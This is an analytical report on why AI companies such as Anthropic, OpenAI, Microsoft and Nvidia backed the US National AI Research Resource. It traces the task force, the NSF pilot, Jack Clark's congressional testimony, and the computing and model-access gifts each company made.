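# Why AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft backed the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)

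## What NAIRR is and how companies became involved

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US government programme that gives researchers, teachers and students outside the big technology companies computing power, data, software and training for work on artificial intelligence. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that pays for much of the basic research at American universities, has run it as a pilot since January 2024. Private companies provide some of these resources, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of cloud computing. Some of these companies had also urged the government to build such a resource.

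The most expensive item is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. People usually measure it in hours on GPUs, chips originally developed for computer graphics that now do most of the computation in training large models. A university laboratory can buy its own GPUs, apply for time on a publicly funded supercomputer, or rent machines over the internet from a cloud provider. Cloud providers can help by issuing cloud credits, which are prepaid allowances that work only for their own services. Companies that make AI models can offer model access, which is permission to send queries to a model without receiving the model itself. This lets researchers test how a commercial system behaves, but they cannot look inside it or train a new one.

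Companies have far more compute than universities do, a gap known as the compute divide. *National AI Research Resource* (2020), an appeal from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gave the example of Meena, a single chatbot on which Google had used nearly $1.5 million of compute. Even OpenAI was short of compute. According to *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from CSIS, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then opened a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft because it saw no other way to compete with Google. Both sums were already far more than a university department could spend, though they look small now.

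Congress set up the NAIRR Task Force to design the programme. In *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force warned that the divide in access to AI resources was also drawing top researchers out of universities and into a small set of corporations. It expected wider access to help research on auditing, testing and AI safety, some of which means checking what companies build. It listed the main users as people at US universities and colleges, non-profits, and federal, state, local and tribal agencies, along with small firms that had won federal research grants, and did not include large companies.

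### From a university campaign to a federal plan

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, then co-directors of the Stanford institute, proposed a public research cloud in October 2019. They then canvassed other universities, and by March 2020 the leaders of 22 universities, including Stanford's, had agreed to a joint letter to the President and Congress. The institute held the letter back when the pandemic struck and published its own appeal instead.

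Companies became involved in June 2020, after members of both parties introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act, which would only assemble experts to write a plan. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) listed Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, IBM and Nvidia among the backers. *Top US AI Research Institutes and Tech Companies Support National AI Research Cloud* (Yuan, 2020) also listed Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

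The backers gave up nothing by endorsing a task force, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could already see a possible new line of federal business. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative*, the platform would probably run on commercial cloud systems, and the task force would decide how to pay the providers. OpenAI was itself a cloud customer and got its computing from Microsoft.

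According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Team Develops a Blueprint for a National AI Research Resource* (2021), the bill became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act. That June the White House and NSF appointed twelve members to the NAIRR task force, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The members included Li and Andrew Moore, who ran AI and industry products at Google Cloud, but no one from Anthropic, OpenAI or Microsoft.

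Companies could still comment, because the task force held two public consultations. The first, from July to October 2021, asked how to design the resource and drew 84 responses. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir responded, as did Anthropic, which was only a few months old but made detailed proposals. The second, in May and June 2022, asked for comments on an interim report. It drew only 24 responses, and most of the big firms did not take part. Anthropic and IBM are the only companies that responded to both. OpenAI responded to neither, despite its support for the 2020 bill. A company's absence is weak evidence of its views, since trade associations also responded, but sending a second set of comments on a long interim report does suggest more than a passing interest.

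The task force's final report, published in January 2023, proposed a budget of $2.6 billion over six years. The resources themselves would take $2.25 billion, spent in rounds of $750 million every two years to keep the hardware up to date. The rest would fund an independent body to run the system and outside evaluators to assess it. The task force wanted the system, at full capacity, to provide enough computing for 150,000 people to each have 1,000 hours per year on machines with four GPUs. Alternatively, it could give 75,000 people the same hours and support up to 120 teams a year working on problems the size of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The plan also called for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

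By then, GPT-3 was more than two years old and no longer a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable and expensive of its day. So even if fully funded, the plan would have given many people a decent amount of compute and a few teams a lot of it, but it would not have put universities level with the leading companies. Any explanation of why those companies supported the plan has to account for this gap.

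The task force did not specify who would get the $2.25 billion. It recommended a mix of computers housed at universities and laboratories and rented commercial cloud, but left the ratio to be settled by funding competitions. It told the operating body to negotiate discounts on cloud contracts. The Stanford group had also favoured a hybrid in 2021, while noting that owning machines is cheaper than renting when demand is nearly continuous. Cloud companies therefore stood to earn something from NAIRR, but the amount was unknown.

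The task force also assumed that companies would want something in return for what they gave. A company could compete to sell its services, or it could make an in-kind contribution of goods or services. In exchange, it might receive access to NAIRR's resources, a source of recruits, chances to collaborate, or information about what researchers learned from using its products.

### The pilot and the missing law

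The plan depended on Congress. Axios' *Universities and nonprofits press Congress* (2023) reports that the draft bill in the final report would have authorised $440 million a year. Later in 2023, members of both parties introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish NAIRR permanently.

The White House moved faster. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, and NSF launched it on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and philanthropies. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, IBM, Nvidia and others. The task force had also outlined a pilot, which relied on extra federal funds for existing computing centres. NSF's pilot relied on company contributions as well.

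The partners' launch statements are positive and mostly alike. Jack Clark of Anthropic hoped to "help democratize access to AI innovation", and OpenAI and Microsoft also spoke of broader access. IBM was the only company to mention the legislation, saying it had endorsed the CREATE AI Act and pressed for full funding. NSF was more open about the commercial side, writing that work with industry could lead to "new markets and revenue streams".

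Congress has been slow to write NAIRR into law. The 2023 bill lapsed when that Congress ended. Sponsors tried again in 2025, and the Office of Senator Young (2026) announced a Senate version on 29 April 2026, with Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Booker as fellow sponsors. According to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*, the bill would formally place NAIRR inside NSF, have a competitively chosen non-government body run it, and give researchers, educators and students access to compute, curated datasets, teaching tools and facilities for testing AI systems. The Office of Senator Husted (2026) was still promoting the bill in mid-May 2026.

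Funding has also been slow. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access to Artificial Intelligence Research*, from Senator Heinrich's office, mentions $30 million for NAIRR in a Senate spending bill for 2025, less than a tenth of what the task force wanted for a single year.

The pilot has continued even though President Trump revoked the order that created it. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reported that it was due to expire in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. NSF has taken two large steps towards making it permanent without waiting for the CREATE AI Act. On 4 August 2026, it announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs, in which state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies will work together to widen access to compute.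 On 1 September, it announced an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center at UT Austin. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*, puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will build a single national portal, support users, coordinate the public and private suppliers, and move suitable parts of the pilot into a lasting system. Bruch also reports that the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, in its first two and a half years.

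As of December 2026, NAIRR has an operator with five years of funding, but only a fraction of the planned money. The operations centre will get $7 million a year, whereas the task force had budgeted about $60 million a year for the body that would run NAIRR. The hubs and the centre together come to $135 million, roughly a twentieth of the $2.6 billion plan. Total federal support is larger, because NSF and other agencies also pay for supercomputers that NAIRR users can access. But the government has not made the large purchase that cloud companies might have hoped for in 2020, and company contributions probably matter more to the programme than its designers intended.

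### Three ways for a company to back NAIRR

"Backing NAIRR" can mean arguing for government funding, endorsing a particular bill, or contributing to the pilot. These cost a company very different amounts, so they are different evidence about what it wants.

Arguing for public money takes a few days of a policy employee's time, so we learn little about a company's motives from the fact that it did so. We learn much more from what it argued for. A cloud provider that urges the government to rent more cloud computing is promoting its own business. A company's support is harder to dismiss when it argues for machines it will never sell, or for research that could embarrass it.

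Endorsing legislation takes even less effort, since somebody else has written the text. IBM did so by name. GIANT FM's *U.S. Senator Young and Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* reported that the head of ITI, a technology trade association, endorsed the new Senate bill in 2026. The political risk is small when a bill has sponsors in both parties, and if the bill fails, a company that endorsed it has spent almost nothing and kept the goodwill.

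In-kind contributions have a real cost, but it is usually lower than the announced figure. Companies tend to value these gifts at the price a customer would pay, while an hour on a machine that would otherwise sit idle costs its owner much less. Gifts can also benefit the company commercially, because researchers who build their code, data and skills around one provider's products may find it expensive to leave, a problem known as lock-in. In-kind contributions are therefore both the most costly form of support and the one with the clearest commercial benefit, so a generous gift is not necessarily better evidence of public spirit than a well-argued letter.

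Support for NAIRR can also reflect different interests at different firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing and Nvidia sells chips, so a well-funded NAIRR would be a customer for all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI joined the pilot as sellers of access to models, and had less to gain from government purchases of hardware.

All of these companies had a lead that NAIRR's supporters wanted to narrow. The Office of Senator Heinrich's *CREATE AI Act Fact Sheet* argues for the bill by citing the tens of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Meta spend on research each year, and how centralised control over advanced AI has become. Both companies joined the pilot. A NAIRR that worked as planned would help small firms experiment, give academics a reason to stay out of industry, and equip people to audit commercial models. This raises the question of why firms that lead in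 AI would want the state to provide such help.

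## What Anthropic and Jack Clark argued for

Anthropic's reasons for backing the NAIRR are unusually well documented. The company commented in both consultations, and Jack Clark, a co-founder who headed its policy work, made the case for the resource to Congress in 2022 and 2024. Stanford HAI (2021) also lists Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft among the external participants in its blueprint for the resource.

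### The 2021 proposal

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NSF ran the 2021 consultation, and their *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021) includes Anthropic's comments, dated 30 September. Anthropic wanted the government to build very little. It proposed making NAIRR a marketplace where academics whose proposals passed review would get credits to spend with whichever approved US cloud provider suited their work. The government would choose the providers by open bidding, with technical experts judging the bids, and might repeat the bidding every three to five years. This would have given the government some protection against lock-in, but researchers whose provider lost the next round would still have had to move their code.

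Anthropic also wanted NAIRR to try the supercomputers that the Department of Energy runs at its national laboratories. It suspected that researchers would find them harder to use than commercial clouds for frontier work, and proposed testing this by comparing what each cost and how quickly people could get experiments running. It advised against spending money on a new "government cloud", partly because using existing commercial machines would be faster and partly because it had found commercial clouds easier to build on than supercomputers. Even on commercial clouds, Anthropic needed several full-time engineers to keep its own cluster stable. It was recommending other companies' products, since it rented cloud computing and did not sell it.

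Anthropic's most distinctive suggestion was to give about 30% of first-year computing capacity to ten or fewer very large projects. The rest would be open to researchers at any US academic institution, and from the second year 10% of grant money would be set aside for people who had not had a NAIRR grant before. Giving so much capacity to so few projects seems to conflict with the aim of democratising access, but Anthropic reasoned that existing federal programmes already funded smaller projects and that large experiments would expose faults in NAIRR early. It also thought that academics should be able to build models on industry's scale, because being able to replicate a system would put them in a position to criticise it.

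Anthropic expected the government to benefit too. If researchers across the country applied to one place for compute, officials could see what those researchers wanted to build and how much compute it took, and could use that information to decide what to fund and which tests to develop. To support this, Anthropic cited a paper by Clark and Jess Whittlestone on why governments should monitor AI development. But officials would have seen only the work done on NAIRR, not the models that companies trained on their own machines or on ones they rented privately.

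### A $4 billion cluster

Anthropic thought the task force's interim report, published by June 2022, lacked ambition and detail. The report proposed that several agencies fund NAIRR together, but did not specify which ones or how much each should contribute. In comments dated 29 June, which appear in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), Anthropic asked for a concrete technical plan with funding recommendations and, ideally, draft legislation. The final report included all of these, although there is no evidence that Anthropic's comments were the reason.

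Anthropic also estimated that a "truly competitive" NAIRR would have about 100,000 GPUs and cost roughly $4 billion for three years. The 2021 comments had already suggested 100,000 chips equivalent to the A100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, along with a million ordinary processors. The price was new, and Anthropic did not break it down. It works out to $40,000 per GPU, or about $1.50 an hour if every chip ran day and night.

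This was a large request for public research. Canada's national platform had 2,610 GPUs in 2021, and Anthropic's cluster would have cost about three times as much per year as the plan the task force eventually published. But the request was small compared with industry spending. Anthropic pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together made more than $124 billion of capital investments in 2021, including offices and warehouses as well as data centres. The cluster would have cost about 1% of that each year.

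Anthropic again suggested reserving about 30% of the capacity for industry-scale projects. On a cluster this size, that would be 30,000 GPUs, or 3,000 each for ten teams. Meta had recently trained a large language model on a little over 900 A100s, according to the same comments. So Anthropic's plan, unlike the task force's, would have let a few academic teams match some of the large models companies were publishing at the time.

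These projects would have gone through an extra review of their potential effects on society. Reviewers might also have considered whether a team intended to share its finished model with other NAIRR users. In 2021 Anthropic had asked only for closer scrutiny of large projects in general and suggested that researchers document the broader impacts of their work.

The other main request was for testbeds, meaning datasets, software and environments for measuring how well and how safely a model performs. Anthropic wanted NAIRR's staff to catalogue existing testbeds, identify gaps and pay researchers to fill them. This would be cheap. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, had estimated that a study of bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of compute, and Anthropic calculated that NAIRR could support thousands of researchers at that price.

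If useful scrutiny costs $100, as that estimate suggests, it is less obvious why anyone needs the $4 billion cluster in the same proposal. Anthropic's answer was that companies tightly control access to their largest models, so academics should be able to build equivalents and study those directly. GovAI's response to the same consultation instead emphasized letting researchers spend their NAIRR compute budgets on querying models that companies host. GovAI also wanted NAIRR to look for ways to encourage companies to take part, possibly including paying them.

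Anthropic recommended that the government start with a basic version of the NAIRR that offered cloud access, datasets, a catalogue of testbeds and support engineers. It did not expect this version to have 100,000 GPUs, but said it should be able to run at least one experiment on more than 100 chips at once, because computing systems behave differently at large scale and the operators would need to learn how to run them.

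### The evidence for a compute divide

Anthropic and Clark relied on a few statistics of varying quality. In the most striking one, Clark told the Senate in 2022 that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s. CSIS explains that this figure comes from a 2018 analysis of the period from 2012 to 2018, when Moore's Law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in chips, would have produced only a sevenfold rise. Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, and Danny Hernandez did the analysis at OpenAI.

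Clark's figure was four years old and came from someone with a stake in the argument, but it holds up fairly well. The 2018 analysis found that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, while GovAI cited a later estimate of roughly six months. Even at that slower rate, compute would have doubled twenty times between 2012 and 2022 and grown about a millionfold, so Clark's figure was probably too low by the time he used it.

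There is also good evidence that academia's share of large experiments had fallen. Anthropic's 2022 comments include a chart of this decline from a paper by Ganguli and colleagues, and Clark told senators that academia had run most large-scale experiments from the 1960s until 2010, whereas industry now ran the vast majority. GovAI noted that every system to set a compute record since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. Industry still led in 2023, when it produced 51 notable machine learning models, compared with 15 from academia and two from governments (Stanford HAI, 2024). Notable models are not always large, so academia's share of the biggest training runs was probably smaller than these figures suggest.

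The evidence of unmet demand came from Canada, where the national computing platform could provide only 22% of the GPUs that researchers requested in 2021 and 24% in 2022. These figures show a real shortage, but the exact percentages may overstate it, since people competing for a scarce resource have a reason to ask for more than they need. The figures also don't cover how much compute companies had. Anthropic had only anecdotal evidence on that. It had several GPUs per researcher, while the academic laboratories it spoke to sometimes had several researchers per GPU. It suggested that the task force measure the gap properly.

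### Clark's case to Congress

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) asked the Senate Commerce Committee for slightly less than Anthropic had asked for. He accepted that industry would probably keep defining the frontier, but argued that academics needed to be close enough to it to help check the safety of the most advanced systems. He said this would make companies more accountable and help improve the systems people were using.

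Clark gave two examples of what outsiders can find. After OpenAI released GPT-3, users discovered that it could do some basic programming. A few years earlier, *Gender Shades* had found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition systems, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later made its own tests of such systems much more detailed. Both examples are good arguments for outside testing but weaker ones for a large cluster, because people were testing systems that companies had already built.

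Clark argued for the cluster partly on governance grounds. If academics could run very large experiments on public machines, somebody would have to decide which experiments to allow, who should help choose the data, and how to test the resulting models. Most companies settled such questions in private. He thought working through them in public might help the government find "smart, lightweight regulations" for powerful models.

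Clark's testimony ends with "strong support" for NAIRR. According to a footnote, an Anthropic model wrote the conclusion. Clark added some specific language and changed a couple of words, so it is unclear whether he or the model wrote the endorsement. He had made the same case in his own words a few pages earlier.

By the time he next testified about NAIRR, on 6 February 2024, the pilot was two weeks old. Clark (2024), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told the House Science Committee that Anthropic had endorsed the CREATE AI Act, and gave estimates of what it cost to train a frontier model:

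| Period | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million to $5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million to $100 million |

Clark thought some systems might cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024 and 2025, and that $1 billion was possible from late 2025. These rough estimates came from Anthropic's own work and its reading of other companies' research papers. Outsiders could not check the internal work, but Anthropic was in a good position to know because it had trained models in each of the ranges from 2020 onwards.

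So before 2020, a university could have paid for a large model out of an ordinary grant. By 2023, a single model at the top of Clark's range would have cost nearly a quarter of the annual budget the task force had proposed for all of NAIRR. A $1 billion model would have cost more than two years of that budget.

The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked how NAIRR could keep up. McKenzie (2024), in *AI Research Advocates Seek to Democratize US Supercomputing Infrastructure*, reports that Clark recommended setting aside part of the resource each year for "a small number of big-ticket projects", which a consortium would choose. This was essentially the 30% idea from 2021. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory agreed and said a similar arrangement had worked during the pandemic, when a public-private consortium matched urgent COVID-19 research with supercomputers.

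NAIRR still falls behind if the money is concentrated, but more slowly. Clark mentioned a company, identified in his footnote as Meta, that expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips by the end of 2024, at a cost of about $10.5 billion. The 100,000-GPU cluster that had looked ambitious in 2022 would have had less than a third as many chips, and older ones. Others were more pessimistic than Clark. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, said at the hearing that OpenAI, for one, doubted that the government could provide enough computing power for outsiders to compete.

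### Why donated access was not enough

In 2024, Clark raised the alternative of companies letting academics use their models, and called it "necessary but not sufficient". Anthropic was already giving some researchers free or subsidised access, mostly for safety research, and had offered access through the pilot for climate change research. Clark named three difficulties with this approach: money, training and selection.

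Anthropic pays to run every query and normally charges for them. It chose to cover the cost for researchers, but Clark warned that other companies might not have the same incentives. Universities cannot easily pay instead. McKenzie reports that one researcher at a Georgia Tech institute used up the institute's monthly ChatGPT budget of $1,000 in a day after switching to a more advanced version.

Anthropic's staff usually had to spend time training outside researchers to get the best performance out of its models and helping them fix problems, which Clark said was a burden for a small company with a lot to do.

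Anthropic favoured safety research when choosing which projects could use its models, because that was the field it understood. Clark admitted that the company did not know whether this was the best use of its models, and that it had no easy way to compare all the projects people might propose.

Selection seems to me the most serious of these problems. The government could solve the first two by paying for queries and hiring people to teach researchers, but a company that decides who may study its models can still turn away the people most likely to embarrass it. Clark presented selection as a problem of limited knowledge and did not mention this conflict of interest.

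He wanted NAIRR to take over some of this work. It could bring scientists together to decide where access to commercial models would be most useful, negotiate with companies on that basis, and develop training materials. It should also have enough compute to run openly available models itself and to study the safety of large systems, so that a "legitimate third-party" could assess them. It would also give young scientists somewhere other than a company to learn how to train very large models. Clark therefore did not see access to companies' models as a replacement for public computing.

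### Clark's newsletter

Clark also writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research. Clark's *Things will be weird. Be not afraid* makes clear that he writes it himself, so it is better evidence of his own views than of Anthropic's policy. Two issues from around late January and early February 2024, shortly before his House testimony, deal with public compute.

In issue 358, Clark covered an attempt by researchers at Oak Ridge and a French university to train language models on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer. They used up to 3,072 of its 75,264 GPUs, about 4%, and ran their largest model, which had a trillion parameters, for only a few steps. Clark called this the US government's biggest public training run and noted that it was small compared with industry's. He asked whether the government would be satisfied with its best machine playing "second fiddle" to private clusters.

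Anthropic suspected in 2021 that government supercomputers would be hard to use, and the researchers in this experiment did have to rewrite or replace a lot of software before they could train anything. Much of the trouble arose because Frontier uses AMD chips, while most AI software was written for Nvidia's, so the experiment doesn't show that public supercomputers in general are hard to use.

In issue 359 of his personal newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark discussed a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, that governments build $1 billion supercomputers. Clark agreed, writing that governments without such machines are "blind" to what is happening at the frontier and that their universities suffer too. He mentioned the NAIRR pilot as a sign that governments were starting to recognize the problem, and disclosed that Anthropic was part of the pilot. His official testimony soon afterwards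 cited the same proposal and made a very similar argument.

### Whether the request lasted

Anthropic (2025) did not mention NAIRR or compute for academics in the ten pages of recommendations it sent OSTP on 6 March 2025 for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It mainly asked for government testing of powerful models, tighter export controls on chips, better security at AI companies, more electricity, faster adoption of AI by federal agencies and closer monitoring of AI's economic effects. The request closest to its earlier proposal was for the government to have the computing infrastructure, including classified systems, to test models for national security risks.

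*Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) does not mention NAIRR either. This omission means less, because Clark was speaking on 25 June to a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, where university computing had little reason to come up. The March omission is harder to explain, because OSTP had asked for priorities across AI policy and Anthropic's response was broad enough to suggest new questions for the American Time Use Survey.

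NAIRR was evidently not among the priorities Anthropic pressed in those two documents, but neither document shows that the company had stopped supporting it. Companies often tailor their requests to what a new administration is likely to want, and the pilot was already running. Anthropic still wanted the government to understand frontier models, and in 2025 it asked for federal testers to do the work it had once hoped universities would share.

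## What the companies gave to the pilot, and on what terms

The companies' contributions to the pilot varied widely in size. Nvidia valued its contribution at $30 million, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million, and Anthropic gave ten researchers access to Claude. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies expected to contribute tens of millions of dollars over two years and the private sector a similar amount. Nvidia and Microsoft therefore probably provided most of the private share.

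None of this paid for researchers' time. Katie Antypas, who directed NSF's office of advanced cyberinfrastructure, compared NAIRR to a telescope. Researchers could ask to use it, she said, but needed grants or industry money to pay themselves. Some have since lost that money. Kelley reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some for work on detecting deepfakes.

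### Microsoft

Microsoft's $20 million was in credits for Azure, its cloud service. In *Broadening AI innovation*, Microsoft also promised access to leading models, tools for research on fairness and privacy, computing that complies with US health privacy law, software for scientific discovery, and chances to work with its scientists. It gave no dollar value for these extras.

Microsoft said the gift was part of a commitment to broaden AI research, and that a national resource was one of its longstanding goals. The post's author had served on the National Security Commission on AI, which proposed an early version of NAIRR, and Microsoft had supported the universities' campaign. The company also hoped to share lessons from the pilot that would inform the design of the full-scale NAIRR. As a cloud company, Microsoft had an interest in that design, because the task force had not settled how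 much of its computing NAIRR would rent.

The credits came with conditions. On its page for applicants, Microsoft offered "select" projects clusters of A100s joined by a fast network, so that many GPUs could work on one model. It preferred teams that could start immediately and keep the GPUs fully busy. Other teams could request smaller machines with up to four A100s or two of the newer H100s. Standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so four A100s, with a total of 320 gigabytes, could hold a model of at most 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

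It is sensible to prefer teams ready to start, since idle GPUs waste credits. But this favours groups experienced with large clusters, while NSF particularly wanted to reach small and rural institutions. Microsoft partly made up for this by letting scientists new to machine learning apply to collaborate with its researchers.

The gift closely resembles what Microsoft had asked the government to buy. Microsoft's first recommendation in its 2021 comments to OSTP and NSF was to use commercial cloud platforms, and it used Azure as its example throughout. The submission includes a diagram of AI technology filled in with Microsoft services, a guide to Azure's virtual machines and a list of Azure's federal security accreditations.

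Microsoft thought commercial clouds could give researchers computing with little or no queueing, and that cloud providers could introduce new AI technology within months. It wanted the cloud to supplement machines that institutions owned, and recommended using several providers. Anthropic, which did not sell commercial cloud services, had also recommended them, so this advice cannot be purely a sales pitch.

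Microsoft was much less ambitious for academics than Anthropic. It suggested no budget or number of GPUs, and emphasised giving researchers existing large models that they could fine-tune, or train further for a specific task. That would make academics more productive, but not necessarily less dependent on the companies that build the models.

Microsoft's other main recommendation was about training. It argued that researchers needed practical skills with current tools and that industry was well placed to teach them, though it accepted that universities should not reorganise degrees around particular products. Its free teaching programme already worked with more than 3,500 faculty members at 450 institutions.

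### Nvidia

Nvidia spread its $30 million contribution over two years. About $24 million of it was computing on DGX, Nvidia's line of AI machines, which researchers used through the cloud. Nvidia also provided software, including licences for the national supercomputing centres.

Researchers got these machines in large blocks. NVIDIA said in June 2026 that it had provided dedicated access to at least four DGX nodes for at least a month, along with technical support. A node normally has eight GPUs, so the smallest allocation was about 32 GPUs. Anthropic thought even a basic NAIRR should be able to run an experiment on 100 chips, about three times as many, but 32 is still far more than most university groups can get to themselves. An allocation of that size would suit a team training a fairly large model much better than a student who needs one GPU for an afternoon.

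Nvidia was unusually direct about what it would get in return. It wrote in *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* that it would "harness insights from researchers using its platform" to improve its technology for science. The task force had predicted that companies would want this kind of information. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argued that AI would best fulfil its potential if access was broad. He may well believe this, but the argument also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI models.

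The government had to spend money to make the gift usable. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes an NSF award that paid the centre to set up and monitor systems for pilot researchers on Nvidia's cloud and to work out the best ways to run their projects. Clark had warned Congress that donated access needs support staff, and the award covered some of that cost.

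### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

According to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts. It also offered up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts for applied research and coursework at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Vocareum, a much less famous education technology company, gave $2.4 million in coding notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students, about twice OpenAI's maximum.

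How far $1 million goes depends on the research. GovAI estimates that a study of bias in GPT-3 costs $100, so $1 million would pay for 10,000 of them. The Georgia Tech researcher who used up $1,000 in a day could have spent $1 million in under three years at that rate.

OpenAI deserves credit for reserving most of its gift for work on safety and evaluation, because people who study the safety and social effects of AI models are among the most likely to publish something unflattering about them. But it only let them send queries to its models. Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, said researchers were eager to "pick apart these models and see what makes them tick", which is hard to do through queries alone.

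Microsoft's gift included access to OpenAI's models through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft's description does not limit this access to research on safety or societal impacts, so a chemist or a linguist whose work did not fit OpenAI's own offer could apply through Microsoft.

Anthropic gave ten climate change researchers access to Claude through its API, the interface that lets software send queries to a model. FedScoop does not report the dollar value. The gift was tiny for the company that had asked for a $4 billion cluster, although Anthropic was a much smaller business than Microsoft or Nvidia and had no computing of its own to rent out. Climate change was also an odd choice of subject, since Anthropic usually favoured safety research. Safety researchers could already apply to Anthropic directly, so the pilot may have been a way to reach other scientists, but the gift did nothing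 to help outsiders audit Claude.

Meta gave access to its Llama family of models. FedScoop and Fierce Sensors list no credits, hardware or money from the company. Meta had already released Llama 2 as a free download in 2023, so it gave researchers little they could not have got without NAIRR. Llama was still useful in combination with the other gifts, because researchers can inspect and retrain a downloaded model if they have GPUs, which Azure credits could supply.

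Neither Meta nor OpenAI had responded to either of the task force's consultations, so there are no detailed proposals from either company to compare with its gift. The gifts also show little about what companies wanted from Congress. The CREATE AI Act was already pending in January 2024, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft mentioned it in its launch statement, though Microsoft did look forward to a full-scale NAIRR. Nearly all the partners left the bill out, so the omission does not imply opposition, but Anthropic and IBM said more explicitly that they wanted a permanent programme.

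### How much computing the gifts could buy

Anthropic's proposed $4 billion cluster gives a rough price of $1.52 per GPU-hour, or about $13,300 to run one GPU for a year. At that price, Microsoft's $20 million would pay for 1,500 GPUs for a year, and Nvidia's $24 million of computing would pay for another 1,800. Together, the two gifts would keep 1,650 GPUs running continuously for the two years of the pilot.

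A single team could have done a lot with 1,650 GPUs, far more than Meta had needed to train a large language model, but the pilot had to serve hundreds of teams. The task force had wanted to serve 150,000 people every year. By its measure of 1,000 hours per person on a four-GPU machine, the Microsoft and Nvidia gifts together would have covered about 7,200 people for one year.

Even these figures are probably too high, because Azure deducts credits at its own rates and Anthropic's estimate was for a huge bulk purchase. If Azure charged $3 per GPU-hour, Microsoft's gift would cover only about 760 GPUs for a year. The full $50 million that the two companies pledged is 1.25% of what Anthropic thought a competitive NAIRR would cost.

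### What researchers used

The pilot grew well beyond its original plan. NSF expected to begin with up to 50 projects and thought it might eventually support 400. By June 2026, NVIDIA was reporting more than 700 projects, and by September NSF counted about 900 research teams and educators. The last two counts are compatible because NSF's is later and includes people who used NAIRR for teaching.

Both counts cover the whole pilot, including projects that ran on government supercomputers, so they don't measure how many people used any one company's gift. Nvidia's machines probably hosted fewer than half of the 700 projects. Its smallest allocation, 32 GPUs for a month, would cost about $35,000 at Anthropic's price and $70,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. At the higher price, $24 million would cover about 340 allocations of that size, and fewer if some teams received more than the minimum.

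NSF described the pilot as proof of demand for a national approach, and the growth in projects supports that. But the counts do not measure how much demand went unmet. That would also require knowing how many applicants NSF turned away and how much less computing the successful ones received than they wanted.

The gifts were also temporary. Nvidia made its commitment for two years, and NAIRR has now outlasted it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NAIRR to keep building partnerships with companies, according to Kelley, so the programme will presumably need them to renew their contributions or find new donors.

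### A much larger gift to the Genesis Mission

Companies have recently promised far more to a different federal programme, the Genesis Mission. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. In October 2026, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium of public and private partners. That is 48 times what Microsoft and Nvidia together pledged to the NAIRR pilot, and nearly as much as the budget for the task force's six-year plan.

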